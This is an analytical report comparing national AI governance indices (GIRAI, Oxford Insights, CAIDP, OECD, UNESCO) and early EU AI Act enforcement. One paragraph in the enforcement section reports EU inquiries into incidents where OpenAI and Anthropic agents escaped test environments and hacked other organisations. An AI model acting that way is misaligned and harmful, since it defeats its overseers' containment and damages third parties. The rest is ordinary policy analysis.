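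Those may have been Norway's own non-binding documents. The OECD lists a plan for AI in health care for 2024–2025 and guidance on AI for the public sector. The government also aligned its national AI guidelines with the EU Act in early 2025, according to the International Trade Administration's *Norway Country Commercial Guide*. Non-binding strategies backed by programmes score nearly as much as binding laws in GIRAI, so a country could rank first without any AI law. Alternatively, the researchers may have credited Norway with the AI Act before it was in force there. Either way, the top-ranked country had no AI-specific law in force when they assessed it.

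Norwegian companies must follow the Act when people in the EU use the output of their AI systems, as BAHR points out. But that does little for a Norwegian job applicant rejected by a Norwegian employer using AI. The gap also matters for policing. In October 2025 Norway's data protection authority recommended adopting the whole Act, including the parts that EEA rules do not cover, according to MLex's *Norway's DPA proposes stronger safeguards in AI Law, ban on biometric recognition*.

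### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office supervises companies that build general-purpose models, and national authorities handle most other AI systems. The office's enforcement powers date from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* lists powers to demand information, access a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. The office can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine for banned practices is €35 million or 7% of turnover.

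The Commission added procedural rules in July 2026. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, these rules allow it to act before it formally opens a case, for example by keeping a model off the market. The office's evaluation unit had only 36 people in late July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the AI Office first used its powers on 24 August, when it sent formal information requests to model builders. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Some requests concerned safety and security. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of the content used to train their models.

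In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published in early December, the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly before the end of the year. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. There is no public record so far of a fine, a corrective order or a recall under the Act. An information request is at most a mild form of inspection, so the Act has barely reached the fourth level of evidence, enforcement.

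The EU has sometimes acted against AI harms through an older law, the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. In January 2026, the Commission used it to open an investigation into X over sexualised images made with its AI tool Grok (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). On 2 December, the first day of the AI Act's ban on sexual deepfakes, the Commission used the same law to question Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

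Enforcement against American companies also carries political risk. When Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Researchers and campaign groups had urged the Commission to use its new AI powers anyway, arguing that the regime would not be credible without penalties.

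The AI Office's work provides little evidence about the national governments whose scores include the Act. National authorities share responsibility for the bans and labelling rules, and will eventually be responsible for most of the high-risk rules. Comparing supervision in Italy and Ireland, for example, would require data on how many inspectors each country's authorities employ, their budgets and how many cases they have opened. GIRAI has no indicator for any of these, and an oversight body earns the same credit regardless of how many inspectors it has. Italy's 1.3-point lead over Ireland is therefore not evidence that it supervises AI more closely.

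### Whether companies changed before the first fine

Even so, a law with fixed dates and large penalties can change behaviour before anyone is fined. There is some evidence that companies have already changed their products or practices because of the Act, which makes counting it early easier to defend.

According to the Commission, most of the relevant developers of the most advanced models have signed a voluntary code of practice on complying with the Act and are following it. The AI Office has held technical meetings with them since 2025 to improve how they assess and reduce risks. Soares names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, according to Help Net Security.

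However, a company that signs the code has only stated a policy, and the claim that companies are following it comes from the Commission, which has an interest in showing that its cooperative approach works. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, and the Commission is now examining incidents at both.

Survey evidence has a similar weakness. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the share of companies without a responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11%. But a company policy, like a law, is a document, and the EU's law is only one possible reason for writing one.

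Computer Weekly's *EU regulation sharpens fear of Norwegian AI exodus* reported that fear of the coming EU AI Act rules was speeding up the departure of AI companies from Norway. If so, the law had an unintended effect there before it applied.

The summaries of training data are a better test, because anyone can check whether a company has published one. The duty to publish applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone over it for the first year. When that year ended, more than 30 companies had neither published a summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. A binding duty with a known start date for fines was therefore not enough to get a sizeable group of companies to publish, though the rate of compliance can't be calculated without a count of those that did.

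## The Government AI Readiness Index: what a high rank shows

The EU AI Act also helps countries in Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index. Iida and colleagues credit EU legislation for much of Western Europe's strength in governance. But the United States, which ranks first with 88.4 points out of 100, would still rank 8th of 195 countries with a governance score of zero. A high rank is mainly evidence of computing power, skills and a strong technology industry. To a lesser extent, it shows that a government has set out what it wants to do with AI and runs good online services.

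### A new question in 2025

Oxford Insights launched the index in 2017. According to its *Government AI Readiness Index 2019* (2019), the index assessed how well placed governments were to use AI in their own operations and in public services. The 2024 edition had roughly the same aim. It grouped 40 indicators into three pillars (government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure), and a country's score was the simple average of its three pillar scores, according to UCLA's *Data Critique*.

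In 2025 the question became "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" The index now has 69 indicators in six pillars. Iida and colleagues give several reasons for the new question. Public services are only one way for people to benefit from AI, since a government can also promote AI in schools, hospitals or private companies. AI also causes harm, and the old question left out a government's role in limiting it. The firm also believes the new question better suits governments, which look to the index for broad, practical advice.

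The attention to harm brings the index closer to measuring responsible governance, but the index now combines responsibility and capacity in one score. Oxford Insights' 2020 edition included a separate ranking on responsible use of AI, based on nine indicators of inclusivity, accountability, privacy and transparency, and Estonia came first. Biometric Update's *National ambitions = dodgy AI policy and deployment?* observed that, with one debatable exception, none of the top fifteen countries had ambitions to dominate the world or even their region.

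Reviewers generally don't treat the main index as a measure of responsibility. The Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025), written shortly before the change of question, classifies it under AI development and adoption, and GIRAI under governance and responsibility. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), which covers the new edition, notes that "readiness" there includes infrastructure, skills and private-sector conditions as well as institutions.

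Ranks from before and after the change are not comparable because the question, indicators and weights all changed at once. China went from 23rd in 2024 to 8th in 2025, Spain from 31st to 13th and Jamaica from 122nd to 99th. Some of this movement may reflect real improvement, but the ranks can't show how much. Iida and colleagues nevertheless describe such moves as progress.

The 2025 edition was the latest on Oxford Insights' website in late October 2026. The firm published the 2023 and 2025 editions in December, so a new one may come out soon.

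### Six pillars, half of them about the economy by weight

The main report gives every country's six pillar scores, but it does not list the 69 indicators or state the weights. The weights can be inferred from the scores. This formula reproduces fourteen of the country totals in the report to within about 0.01 points:

score = 0.10 × policy capacity + 0.25 × AI infrastructure + 0.15 × governance + 0.15 × public sector adoption + 0.25 × development and diffusion + 0.10 × resilience

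Where the report doesn't state a country's total, the figures below come from this formula.

The pillar definitions and the examples in the regional chapters give a fair idea of what kind of evidence each pillar uses. The last column of the table is inferred from them.

| Pillar | Weight | What it covers | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 10% | A national vision for AI, resources for it, international cooperation | Documents, budgets and agreements |
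| AI infrastructure | 25% | Computing power, technical infrastructure, access to good data | Statistics on physical and technical capacity |
| Governance | 15% | Principles for AI, government practices and structures, regulatory compliance | Documents and institutions |
| Public sector adoption | 15% | Digital policy, testing and scaling of AI in government, online services | Practice, partly by proxy |
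| Development and diffusion | 25% | Skills, maturity of the AI industry, use of AI by companies and researchers | Economic and research statistics |
| Resilience | 10% | Handling of AI's social, economic and environmental effects, and of security risks | Plans and institutions, with some background conditions |

Indicators of computing power, skills and online services probably come largely from other organisations' datasets, as GIRAI's background conditions do. But for strategies and principles, researchers have to find documents and code them. Iida and colleagues, for example, counted thirteen countries in sub-Saharan Africa whose AI strategies commit to monitoring risks, and only four with a detailed method for assessing them.

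None of the six definitions mentions inspections, orders or fines. Of the five levels of evidence, the index therefore covers stated policy, some binding rules and a fair amount of implementation. It also includes a good deal of information on a country's wealth and industry, which falls outside those levels.

Two components, "AI infrastructure" and "development and diffusion", make up half of the score. Without them, and with the other weights in the same proportions, Denmark would rank first, followed by France, Estonia (up from 21st), the Netherlands and the United States.

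Governments have some influence over the economic half. India acquired 38,000 processors for running AI, against an initial target of 10,000, and Kazakhstan launched a domestic supercomputer in 2025. Counting such things suits the index's question, because a government cannot harness AI without computers and skilled people. But the counts show little about how carefully a government uses them, and a poor country cannot acquire them by governing well.

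### Policy capacity: why Egypt scores 100 and Switzerland 39

Egypt, Serbia, the United Kingdom and Australia all have the maximum score of 100 on policy capacity. Iran has 84.5, the same as Germany and more than France. Switzerland has 39, the same as Libya.

These scores look odd as a measure of how capable each government is of making policy. They make more sense as a measure of whether it has published a national AI strategy, how recent the strategy is and what comes with it. The report describes the state of the strategy in a number of countries, and the scores follow those descriptions quite closely:

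| Country | AI strategy, according to Iida and colleagues | Policy capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Updated version released in 2025 | 100 |
| New Zealand | First strategy released in 2025 | 92 |
| Israel | First strategy released in 2025 | 92 |
| Nigeria | Recent strategy with a detailed roadmap | 80.5 |
| Türkiye | Commitments from several years ago unfulfilled | 77 |
| Jamaica | New strategy in 2025 | 50 |
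| Croatia | Plan for 2026–2028 announced | 34.5 |
| Albania | First strategy announced | 23 |
| Fiji | First strategy due in 2027 | 15.5 |
| Turkmenistan | None | 11.5 |
| Afghanistan | None | 0 |

Türkiye scores 77 on this pillar, although Iida and colleagues write that it has not fulfilled commitments in its national strategy. El Salvador, which they list among the countries with an AI law, has no strategy and scores 12. Apparently a government can score well without fully carrying out its strategy, and having a law does not ensure a good score.

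All but three of the 195 scores are whole or half numbers, and the lowest ones (0, 4, 8, 12, 15.5) recur often. Continuous data would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so the pillar is probably a short checklist on which researchers award fixed numbers of points.

A checklist of this kind would explain how Iran ties with Germany. The report does not discuss Iran's policies, but the pillar's definition covers whether a government has a clear vision, has assigned resources to it and cooperates internationally, not what the vision is for. The index does distinguish between the two governments in a separate pillar, governance, where Iran scores only 44.

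The pillar includes international cooperation, which may well help explain Serbia's score of 100. In 2025 Serbia held the presidency of the Central European Initiative, a regional forum, and a ministerial conference on AI took place in Belgrade. Serbia scores only 36 on development and diffusion and ranks 40th overall.

Some independent evidence suggests that Egypt's score of 100 reflects more than a strategy document. According to iAfrica's *Egypt Tops Africa in Oxford Insights’ 2025 Government AI Readiness Index*, the country's new strategy covers governance, applications, data, infrastructure, the innovation ecosystem and talent. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) assesses how far twenty African governments have moved from strategy to implementation, using a twelve-point scale that includes institutions, funding, legal grounding and monitoring. Egypt shared the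 highest score because of its strong institutions and visible pilot projects.

But Ethiopia tied for the highest score, and Kenya came close behind. On Oxford Insights' policy capacity pillar, Ethiopia scores 49.5 and Kenya 69, both well below Nigeria's 80.5, yet Onunwa and Shehu's measure, which concentrates on delivery, places Nigeria behind all three leaders. Levy Yeyati (2025) similarly argues in *Are we ready for AI?* that readiness indices in general misrepresent countries' capabilities by rewarding formal strategies and patents.

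Switzerland's 39 is harder to explain. Iida and colleagues also write that New Zealand had been the only OECD member without an AI strategy. If so, Switzerland and Slovakia both have one, though Slovakia scores 19 and Switzerland's score is about what one would expect of a country that makes AI policy through several separate documents and institutions, without one dedicated, funded strategy.

Iida and colleagues stress that governments can take different paths to readiness. They call their framework normative because it sets out what governments should think about, but they aim to be "agonistic", or open to different approaches, about how governments apply it. For example, one country may regulate AI by law while another uses voluntary programmes. Switzerland's score suggests that this openness has limits. With 100 on policy capacity and no other change, Switzerland would rise from 26th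 to 14th, so a government that sees no need for a national AI strategy ranks lower for not having one.

### Governance: why Saudi Arabia scores higher than the United States

Saudi Arabia has the sixth-highest governance score in the world:

| Country | Governance score |
|---|---|
| Ireland | 94.6 |
| Saudi Arabia | 93.2 |
| United Kingdom | 92.3 |
| China | 91.1 |
| Viet Nam | 88.1 |
| United States | 82.5 |
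| Canada | 76.9 |
| Chile | 53.5 |
| Zimbabwe | 53.0 |

Oxford Insights defines governance as having clear principles for developing and adopting AI while "protecting people's rights and societal interests". It says the government should promote those principles through its own practices and structures, support others in applying them and maintain an environment for regulatory compliance. Elsewhere the report describes the pillar as how a country manages and monitors data and AI.

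A centralised state can meet much of this definition by publishing principles, setting up a data authority and issuing compliance rules, and it can do so faster than a country where a parliament, courts and regional governments all have a say. This probably explains much of Saudi Arabia's score, though the report does not break the score down by indicator. Six countries, including ones as different as Peru, Slovenia and the United Arab Emirates, have exactly 72.5, which again suggests that the scoring is at least partly a checklist.

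Iida and colleagues describe US federal policy as shifting from ethical safeguards towards competitiveness. They also mention a new California law, SB 53, that sets requirements for developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) and fines of up to $1 million. A score of 82.5 seems plausible for a country with many agencies and standards but little federal AI law. Surprisingly, though, the United States scores higher on governance than Canada, where the privacy commissioner has investigated AI companies.

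The firm says its measures capture whether governments achieve good outcomes while upholding rights and freedoms. The results suggest that these measures carry little weight. China scores 14 points higher than Canada on governance and about 10 points higher on resilience. Saudi Arabia is one of the 35 countries where GIRAI's researchers documented government misuse of AI, but this has no visible effect on its governance score in the Government AI Readiness Index.

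The EU AI Act affects scores less predictably here than in GIRAI. Governance scores within the EU range from 70.6 for Croatia to 94.6 for Ireland, so national measures matter a great deal. Norway, where the Act is not in force, scores 94.02, the same as Denmark, where it is. As with GIRAI, it is unclear whether Norway achieved this through its own measures alone.

### Public sector adoption: China level with Burkina Faso

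Iida and colleagues believe that 8th place understates China's readiness and that the gap with the United States is almost certainly narrower than the ranking suggests. They give three reasons why outsiders find China hard to measure: its government reveals little about its initiatives, data on where it uses AI are hard to get, and the country's technology industry runs largely on domestic platforms and standards.

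The problem probably lies in the public sector adoption pillar, where China scores only 49, compared with between 74 and 93 on the other five pillars. That puts it roughly level with Burkina Faso (48) and well behind Uganda (71). If China had Germany's score of 83 on this pillar, it would rank second in the world.

A closed government loses points in this index because nobody can document its use of AI, whereas in GIRAI it may avoid the misuse penalty because nobody can document its misuse. Secrecy probably has little effect on the scores for policy capacity and governance, because even secretive governments publish strategies and principles.

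Public sector adoption is the pillar closest to the index's original question, but it partly measures online services rather than AI use. Oxford Insights treats a government's capacity to deliver services online as evidence that it has scaled up AI, but a country can have an excellent online tax system without any AI in it. Estonia, famous for digital government, scores 99.6. Bhutan scores 73 and the United Kingdom 69, though Bhutan's government seems unlikely to use more AI than Britain's.

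Iida and colleagues attribute the Pacific region's relatively good result on the Resilience pillar to Australia and New Zealand, which have set up AI safety institutes and joined an international network of them. They also note that Kenya, 18th in the world on this pillar, is the network's only African member. Joining the network does not show that an institute does valuable work, and nothing in the report shows how the firm assesses what the institutes have done.

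### The December 2025 release and its correction

Oxford Insights published the 2025 edition in December 2025 and replaced the report with a new version in January 2026. It says in a footnote to the new ranking that the December publication contained incorrect scores and ranks, and that the data are now validated. The footnote does not give the cause of the errors.

News reports from the weeks in between preserve many of the original figures. The December figures below come from Cruz's *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (2025), iAfrica, and Report's *Azerbaijan climbs 41 positions in Government AI Readiness Index* (2026).

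| Country | December rank | Corrected rank | December score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6 | 8 | 75.6 | 76.3 |
| Philippines | 49 | 43 | 57.8 | 60.5 |
| Egypt | 51 | 52 | 57.5 | 59.1 |
| Kazakhstan | 60 | 58 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
| Azerbaijan | 70 | 69 | 49.0 | 51.9 |
| Georgia | 84 | 87 | 43.1 | 42.8 |
| Armenia | 108 | 103 | 37.2 | 38.9 |
| Turkmenistan | 166 | 159 | 20.8 | 22.5 |

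Taiwan dropped from 26th to 31st and Indonesia from 42nd to 46th. Because most scores in the table went up, China and Egypt lost places even though they gained points. Scores near the top are very close, with less than one point separating the Netherlands in 4th place from China in 8th in the corrected version.

The error was probably in the data or in how the firm processed them, not in the weights, because the formula that reproduces the corrected totals also reproduces Azerbaijan's December total. Azerbaijan's pillar scores for policy capacity and public sector adoption are the same in both versions, but governance rose from 50 to 60 and AI infrastructure from 46 to 51. Development and diffusion rose slightly, and resilience fell slightly.

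Governments had already announced their results before the correction came out. Kazakhstan's AI ministry reported on 24 December that the country ranked 60th, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Leads Central Asia in Government AI Readiness, Ranks 60th Globally*. Egypt's communications minister said the results reflected the country's progress in using AI to deliver services. The correction raised Kazakhstan to 58th, the rank given in The Astana Times' *South and Central Asia Steps Up AI Readiness* (2026) in January. On 5 January, Report was still using the December figures.

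Parts of the corrected report's text still don't match its table. The text gives the Philippines a rise of seven places, which was correct for its December rank of 49th, but the rise is thirteen on the corrected figures. The text also gives Australia 73.1 points and 9th place, but Australia's pillar scores add up to 75.7, and a score of 73.1 would put it 13th. New Zealand is 38th in the text and 37th in the table.

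The 20 December version of *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues, 2023) also contains minor corrections to one published two weeks earlier. Errors are hard to avoid in a dataset of 195 countries, and replacing a faulty report within weeks is responsible. But the Philippines' rank changed by six places with no change in its policies, nearly as much as the seven-place rise that made headlines there.

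### Paid work for governments and evidence from them

Oxford Insights is a consultancy that openly counts some of the governments it ranks among its clients. In the 2025 report, its chief executive calls it a privilege to have supported many governments in their work on AI. The case studies on its website include a project on public-sector AI skills for Kenya's government and the UN Development Programme, one on data sharing for a Bulgarian ministry, and several for British departments. Kenya ranks 68th, Bulgaria 59th and the United Kingdom 3rd.

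The report does not say which of the 195 governments have paid the firm, or how the firm keeps its consultants' work separate from the scoring. It names the index's advisory council, whose members include an adviser to Bangladesh's AI programme and a director at AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme. People in such jobs know a lot about AI in government, but they also have an interest in how their own countries score.

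There is no evidence that clients get better scores, and the modest ranks of Kenya and Bulgaria suggest that paying for advice doesn't secure a place near the top. A subtler risk is that the firm advises governments to do what its index measures. If a consultancy believes that every country needs a national AI strategy, it will probably recommend one to clients and give points for one in its ranking. The firm may be sincere in doing both, but the client's rank would still rise. Outsiders could check for this if the firm published a list of its clients next to the scores.

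Oxford Insights' *Cities Integrating AI Into Public Services With No Common Framework* (2026) draws on a study of Abu Dhabi to propose a similar index for cities, which are new potential clients for the firm.

Oxford Insights addresses missing information mainly by inviting governments to submit evidence for the 2026 edition. In an August 2026 article, the firm argued for this on the grounds that an index measures only what its researchers can find. Submissions could help a country whose programmes are poorly documented online, or documented only in a language the researchers don't read.

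Evidence submitted by governments could also introduce a new bias. A government will send evidence of its successes but is unlikely to report abandoned projects or harm to citizens. The invitation in the report does not explain how the firm will check what it receives. Governments with staff to spare and an interest in their rank will also submit more. Kazakhstan has a ministry for AI, which announced the country's result within days of publication. In Afghanistan, according to Iida and colleagues, AI has hardly featured in policy discussions.

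## Indices based on international principles: CAIDP, OECD and UNESCO

A government will find a low rank harder to dismiss if the index is based on texts it has endorsed than if it uses a definition the government never agreed to, such as Oxford Insights' definition of readiness. The OECD's members adopted a Recommendation on AI in 2019, with ten principles for trustworthy AI, and updated it in 2024. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021. Neither recommendation is legally binding. The Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024.

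The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) ranks countries as an outside assessor, using international principles. The OECD and UNESCO work with the governments they assess, and neither publishes its results as a ranking.

### CAIDP's twelve metrics

A foreword to the first edition of CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2020) says the world needs a way to measure progress and "close the gap between principles and practices". That edition covered 30 countries. The 2026 edition covers 90 and has 8,546 footnotes, about 95 per country. More than 1,400 researchers, all trained in CAIDP's own policy clinic, worked on it. According to Rotenberg, they score each country on twelve metrics using legal texts, official documents and other verifiable government actions.

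| Type of metric | What CAIDP looks for | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | The OECD AI Principles, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the Council of Europe's AI treaty, guidance on AI and privacy | 4 |
| Implementation of an international text | The OECD AI Principles, the Universal Declaration, the UNESCO Recommendation | 3 |
| Domestic policy and institutions | Public participation in AI policy (listed twice), accessible policy documents, an independent AI agency, algorithmic transparency | 5 |

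The repeated item is probably a mistake in Rotenberg's presentation. Either way, at least a third of the metrics concern endorsement. Endorsement is stated policy, which is the lowest of the five levels of evidence.

Nearly every government accepts the Universal Declaration of Human Rights at least formally, so endorsement hardly distinguishes one country from another. Implementing the declaration is a much harder test, but it covers a country's whole human rights record, most of which has nothing to do with AI. That suits an index of democratic values, though it makes a country's tier partly a judgement of its political system.

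The treaty metric is more informative, but a signature is a weak commitment because the treaty's obligations bind a signatory only after it ratifies and the treaty enters into force. Rotenberg counts 45 countries that have signed or ratified the treaty, and calls it the first legally binding one on AI. In May 2026 Rotenberg was still asking whether enough countries would ratify the treaty for it to enter into force.

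The effect of the endorsement metrics on a score depends on how a country does on the rest. Suppose that each metric is worth one point, with half a point for a partial yes, and compare two hypothetical countries:

| | Endorsement (of 4) | Other metrics (of 8) | All twelve metrics | Without endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 4 | 4 | 67% | 50% |
| Country B | 1 | 6 | 58% | 75% |

A country that endorses every set of principles but meets half of the other metrics can rank above a country that endorses few but meets more of those metrics. If endorsements are removed from the score, the second country ranks higher.

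The United States has endorsed at least three of the four texts: the Universal Declaration in 1948, the OECD principles in 2019 and the treaty in 2024. If it got half marks on the other nine metrics (an illustrative assumption, not CAIDP's own answers), it would score about 63% in total and 50% without the endorsement metrics. A signature also stays on the record after a government loses interest. Rotenberg says the Trump administration has stopped engaging with the treaty, but he still counts the United States among the signatories.

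However, endorsement is not enough for a high ranking. China, Russia and India are all in the fourth of CAIDP's five tiers, although all three belong to the G20, whose leaders endorsed AI principles based on the OECD's in June 2019 (OECD, 2024). CAIDP also keeps any government that excludes civil society from AI policy out of the top tier, whatever its strengths elsewhere. Neither GIRAI nor the Oxford Insights index appears to have such a rule.

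### Canada in the top tier, the United States in the third

Rotenberg names six countries in the top tier of the 2026 edition: Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. France and Germany are in the second tier. The United States dropped to the third because, in CAIDP's view, the Trump administration revoked its predecessor's executive order on AI, rolled back requirements for algorithmic accountability and left international bodies. *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index* (Whitford, 2026) suggests that state laws may have kept the country in the middle of the ranking.

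Rotenberg lists a mixture of laws, memberships and reputation as the strengths of the top six. He mentions the treaty for five of them. Switzerland's other strengths are its neutrality, its multilateralism and Geneva's role as a centre for AI governance, none of which shows that a Swiss company or ministry has to do anything differently. Only the Netherlands' entry mentions enforcement, specifically of the EU's data protection law.

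Rotenberg attributes Canada's place in the top tier partly to its having "advanced" the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that failed in Parliament. Elsewhere in the same presentation, he lists the bill as in progress, then says it failed and that Canada's rank reflects its existing strengths. Canada does have strengths, including its privacy law, its privacy commissioner and a directive on automated decisions by the federal government. But even GIRAI gives very little credit for a draft law, and a failed bill deserves less.

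Japan's ranking raises a question about how CAIDP reads laws. Rotenberg describes Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act as a risk-based framework with human oversight. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* describes it as relying on guidance, information requests and public disclosure, with no penalties for private companies. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the second is more useful for knowing what happens to a company that ignores the law.

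South Korea was one of the five leaders in CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), along with Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, but it is missing from Rotenberg's top six for 2026. Its absence is puzzling because South Korea has a general AI law, dating from January 2025, with obligations for high-impact sectors, while Canada has no such law. Other metrics may explain this, because CAIDP assesses much more than legislation.

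A high tier is therefore evidence that a country is a democracy, takes part in international AI diplomacy and has some legal protections, usually for personal data. It is weaker evidence that the government restrains AI companies.

### An index maker that campaigns for what it scores

CAIDP is also an advocacy group. According to Rotenberg, it helped draft the Council of Europe's treaty and campaigned for countries to sign it. Its index gives countries credit for signing. CAIDP also files complaints with regulators and briefs in court, including a July 2026 brief supporting a California law on training data transparency.

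Organisations whose texts CAIDP uses have endorsed its work. The Council of Europe's secretary general calls its report a trusted global reference. In an endorsement that CAIDP publishes, a senior UNESCO official says her agency is proud to partner with CAIDP. CAIDP advises both organisations on policy, as well as the OECD, the EU and national governments.

None of this makes the scores wrong. CAIDP is open about what it campaigns for, and it knows the treaty well enough to track it. But the index treats a country's refusal to sign as a failing, while a critic of the treaty would see it as a reasonable policy choice. Rotenberg says the researchers are also actively shaping AI policy in their home countries, which gives them local knowledge and possibly a stake in how those countries score. The footnotes are the best protection against bias, since anyone can follow them to the original documents.

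CAIDP revises its work in response to criticism and reviews old scores each year. In *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values 2022*, CAIDP says reviewers asked for more detail on human rights and for coverage of AI in immigration and criminal justice, and promises to address these in the next edition. It also changes its metrics as international bodies adopt new texts. It updated them for the UNESCO Recommendation, then for two resolutions by an international assembly of data protection authorities, one on facial recognition in 2022 and one on generative AI in 2023. These changes keep the index current, but a country's score can fall just because it has not yet endorsed the latest text.

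Tech Policy Press' *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* reports that 64% of countries with meaningful AI policies are in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, the Middle East and Oceania. It presents this as evidence against the assumption that AI governance is more mature in the EU and North America. But the five regions listed contain roughly three quarters of the world's countries, so the figure doesn't show that they are ahead.

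### The OECD.AI Index: half of the ten principles

The OECD published its own index on 19 February 2026. The index combines 28 indicators and covers only OECD members, though the organisation hopes to add other governments that have endorsed its AI principles. According to *ОЕСР* (2026), a summary by Ukraine's national repository of academic texts (НРАТ), the OECD calculated results for 2023 and 2024 and found wide differences between countries.

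The OECD's ten principles come in two halves. Five describe what trustworthy AI is like and cover matters such as human rights, transparency, safety and accountability. The other five are recommendations to governments, and the index's five components follow these, as listed by the OECD:

1. Investing in AI research and development.
2. Fostering an inclusive ecosystem that enables AI.
3. Shaping an enabling and interoperable governance and policy environment.
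4. Building human capacity and preparing for changes in the labour market.
5. Cooperating internationally on trustworthy AI.

The index is built around the half of the principles least concerned with how AI affects people. Three of its five components, research, ecosystems and skills, are mostly about capacity. Rules on AI would fit most naturally under the third component, but even there the recommendation calls for an "enabling" environment.

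An earlier version of the OECD's *AI Index* page described a broader framework, based on all ten principles, that would assess whether AI policies and practices were trustworthy as well as innovative. According to the НРАТ summary, the index is modular, so the OECD can add indicators as they become available. Perhaps comparable data for 38 countries exist on research and skills but not yet on accountability or safety.

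In its notice of the technical paper, the OECD (2026) says that the index measures "national AI capabilities" and tracks progress on the Recommendation. The OECD's current *AI Index* page, however, says that the index does not measure overall AI readiness and is neither a country ranking nor an absolute measure of implementation. The index still gives countries comparable composite scores, so a journalist can easily turn them into a ranking.

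### Governments as members, sources and subjects

The OECD is measuring its own member governments. Its staff presented the methodology and results five times to a working party of officials from those governments, and the OECD promised a "government-endorsed methodology" on its early project page. A separate group of experts met eight times over two years. It included people from Stanford, Georgetown University, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which paid for the work.

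Many of the indicators come from the OECD's AI policy observatory, which gets some of its information on national policies from governments themselves. This helps because officials know about programmes that do not appear on any website and can correct outsiders who misread a law. A government that helped design an index will also find it harder to dismiss a bad result.

The drawback is that officials choose what to report, as they do when Oxford Insights invites evidence from governments. Members can also influence what the OECD measures. An indicator that embarrassed several large members would have to get through repeated discussions with their delegates. There is no evidence that any government had an indicator removed, and statistics on research or skills are harder to slant than descriptions of policy. But the design makes the OECD unlikely to ask some questions, such as how often a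 member has enforced its AI rules against its own companies.

A membership organisation can still rank countries. The OECD has an index of digital government, and Biometric Update's *South Korea, Australia, Portugal top OECD Digital Government Index for 2025* reports scores from 0.95 for South Korea to 0.24 for Romania. Data for Germany and the United States were unavailable. A ranking that depends on governments for its data can therefore leave out some of the largest member countries, while CAIDP can score a country whether or not its officials cooperate.

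Officials using the OECD's *AI Policy Toolkit* fill in a questionnaire about their own country's policies and receive suggested priorities, but no score or ranking. Each part takes about 15 to 30 minutes, which may be enough for a ministry to notice that it has no plan for AI skills, but hardly enough to find out whether its existing plans work.

### UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology

UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology examines how prepared a country is to carry out the UNESCO Recommendation, on which GIRAI also bases many of its topics. It covers five dimensions: legal, social and cultural, economic, scientific and educational, and technological. UNESCO conducts the assessment with the country's government, and the result is a country report with recommendations rather than a rank.

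The first question in the UNESCO questionnaire is whether the government currently has plans to implement the Recommendation. An outside researcher could only guess at the answer, because plans are often unpublished. But a plan is weaker evidence than a published strategy, and a government has an incentive to answer yes.

It is hard to tell how widely countries have used the methodology. CAIDP wrote in 2025 that "many countries" had implemented it, and Rotenberg reported in 2026 that more countries in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa had completed it, but neither gave a number.

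There is even less evidence that the reports changed anything. The best candidate is Peru, whose AI rules Rotenberg links to its UNESCO assessment. But Rotenberg does not identify any provision of the wide-ranging decree of September 2025 that came from the assessment. The assessment's effect would be hard to isolate in any case, because a government that agrees to have its AI policy assessed is probably already planning to change it.

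CAIDP seems to treat completing the assessment as progress. Its 2025 edition says that countries that implemented the methodology were "signaling progress" on the UNESCO Recommendation, and implementing that Recommendation is one of its twelve metrics. If CAIDP gives credit for completing the assessment, a country could gain points even if the assessment found it badly prepared.

### Outside pressure or inside information

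CAIDP and the OECD treated the change in American policy very differently. CAIDP publicly lowered the United States' tier and gave its reasons. The OECD's results stop at 2024, just before President Trump took office and revoked his predecessor's executive order, and the OECD advises caution in reading changes from one year to the next. Timing accounts for much of the difference, but an organisation like the OECD also has to consider whether its members will stay. A harsh public grade could give a government another reason to leave, and Rotenberg counts 66 international organisations that the United States has left, including some important to AI governance.

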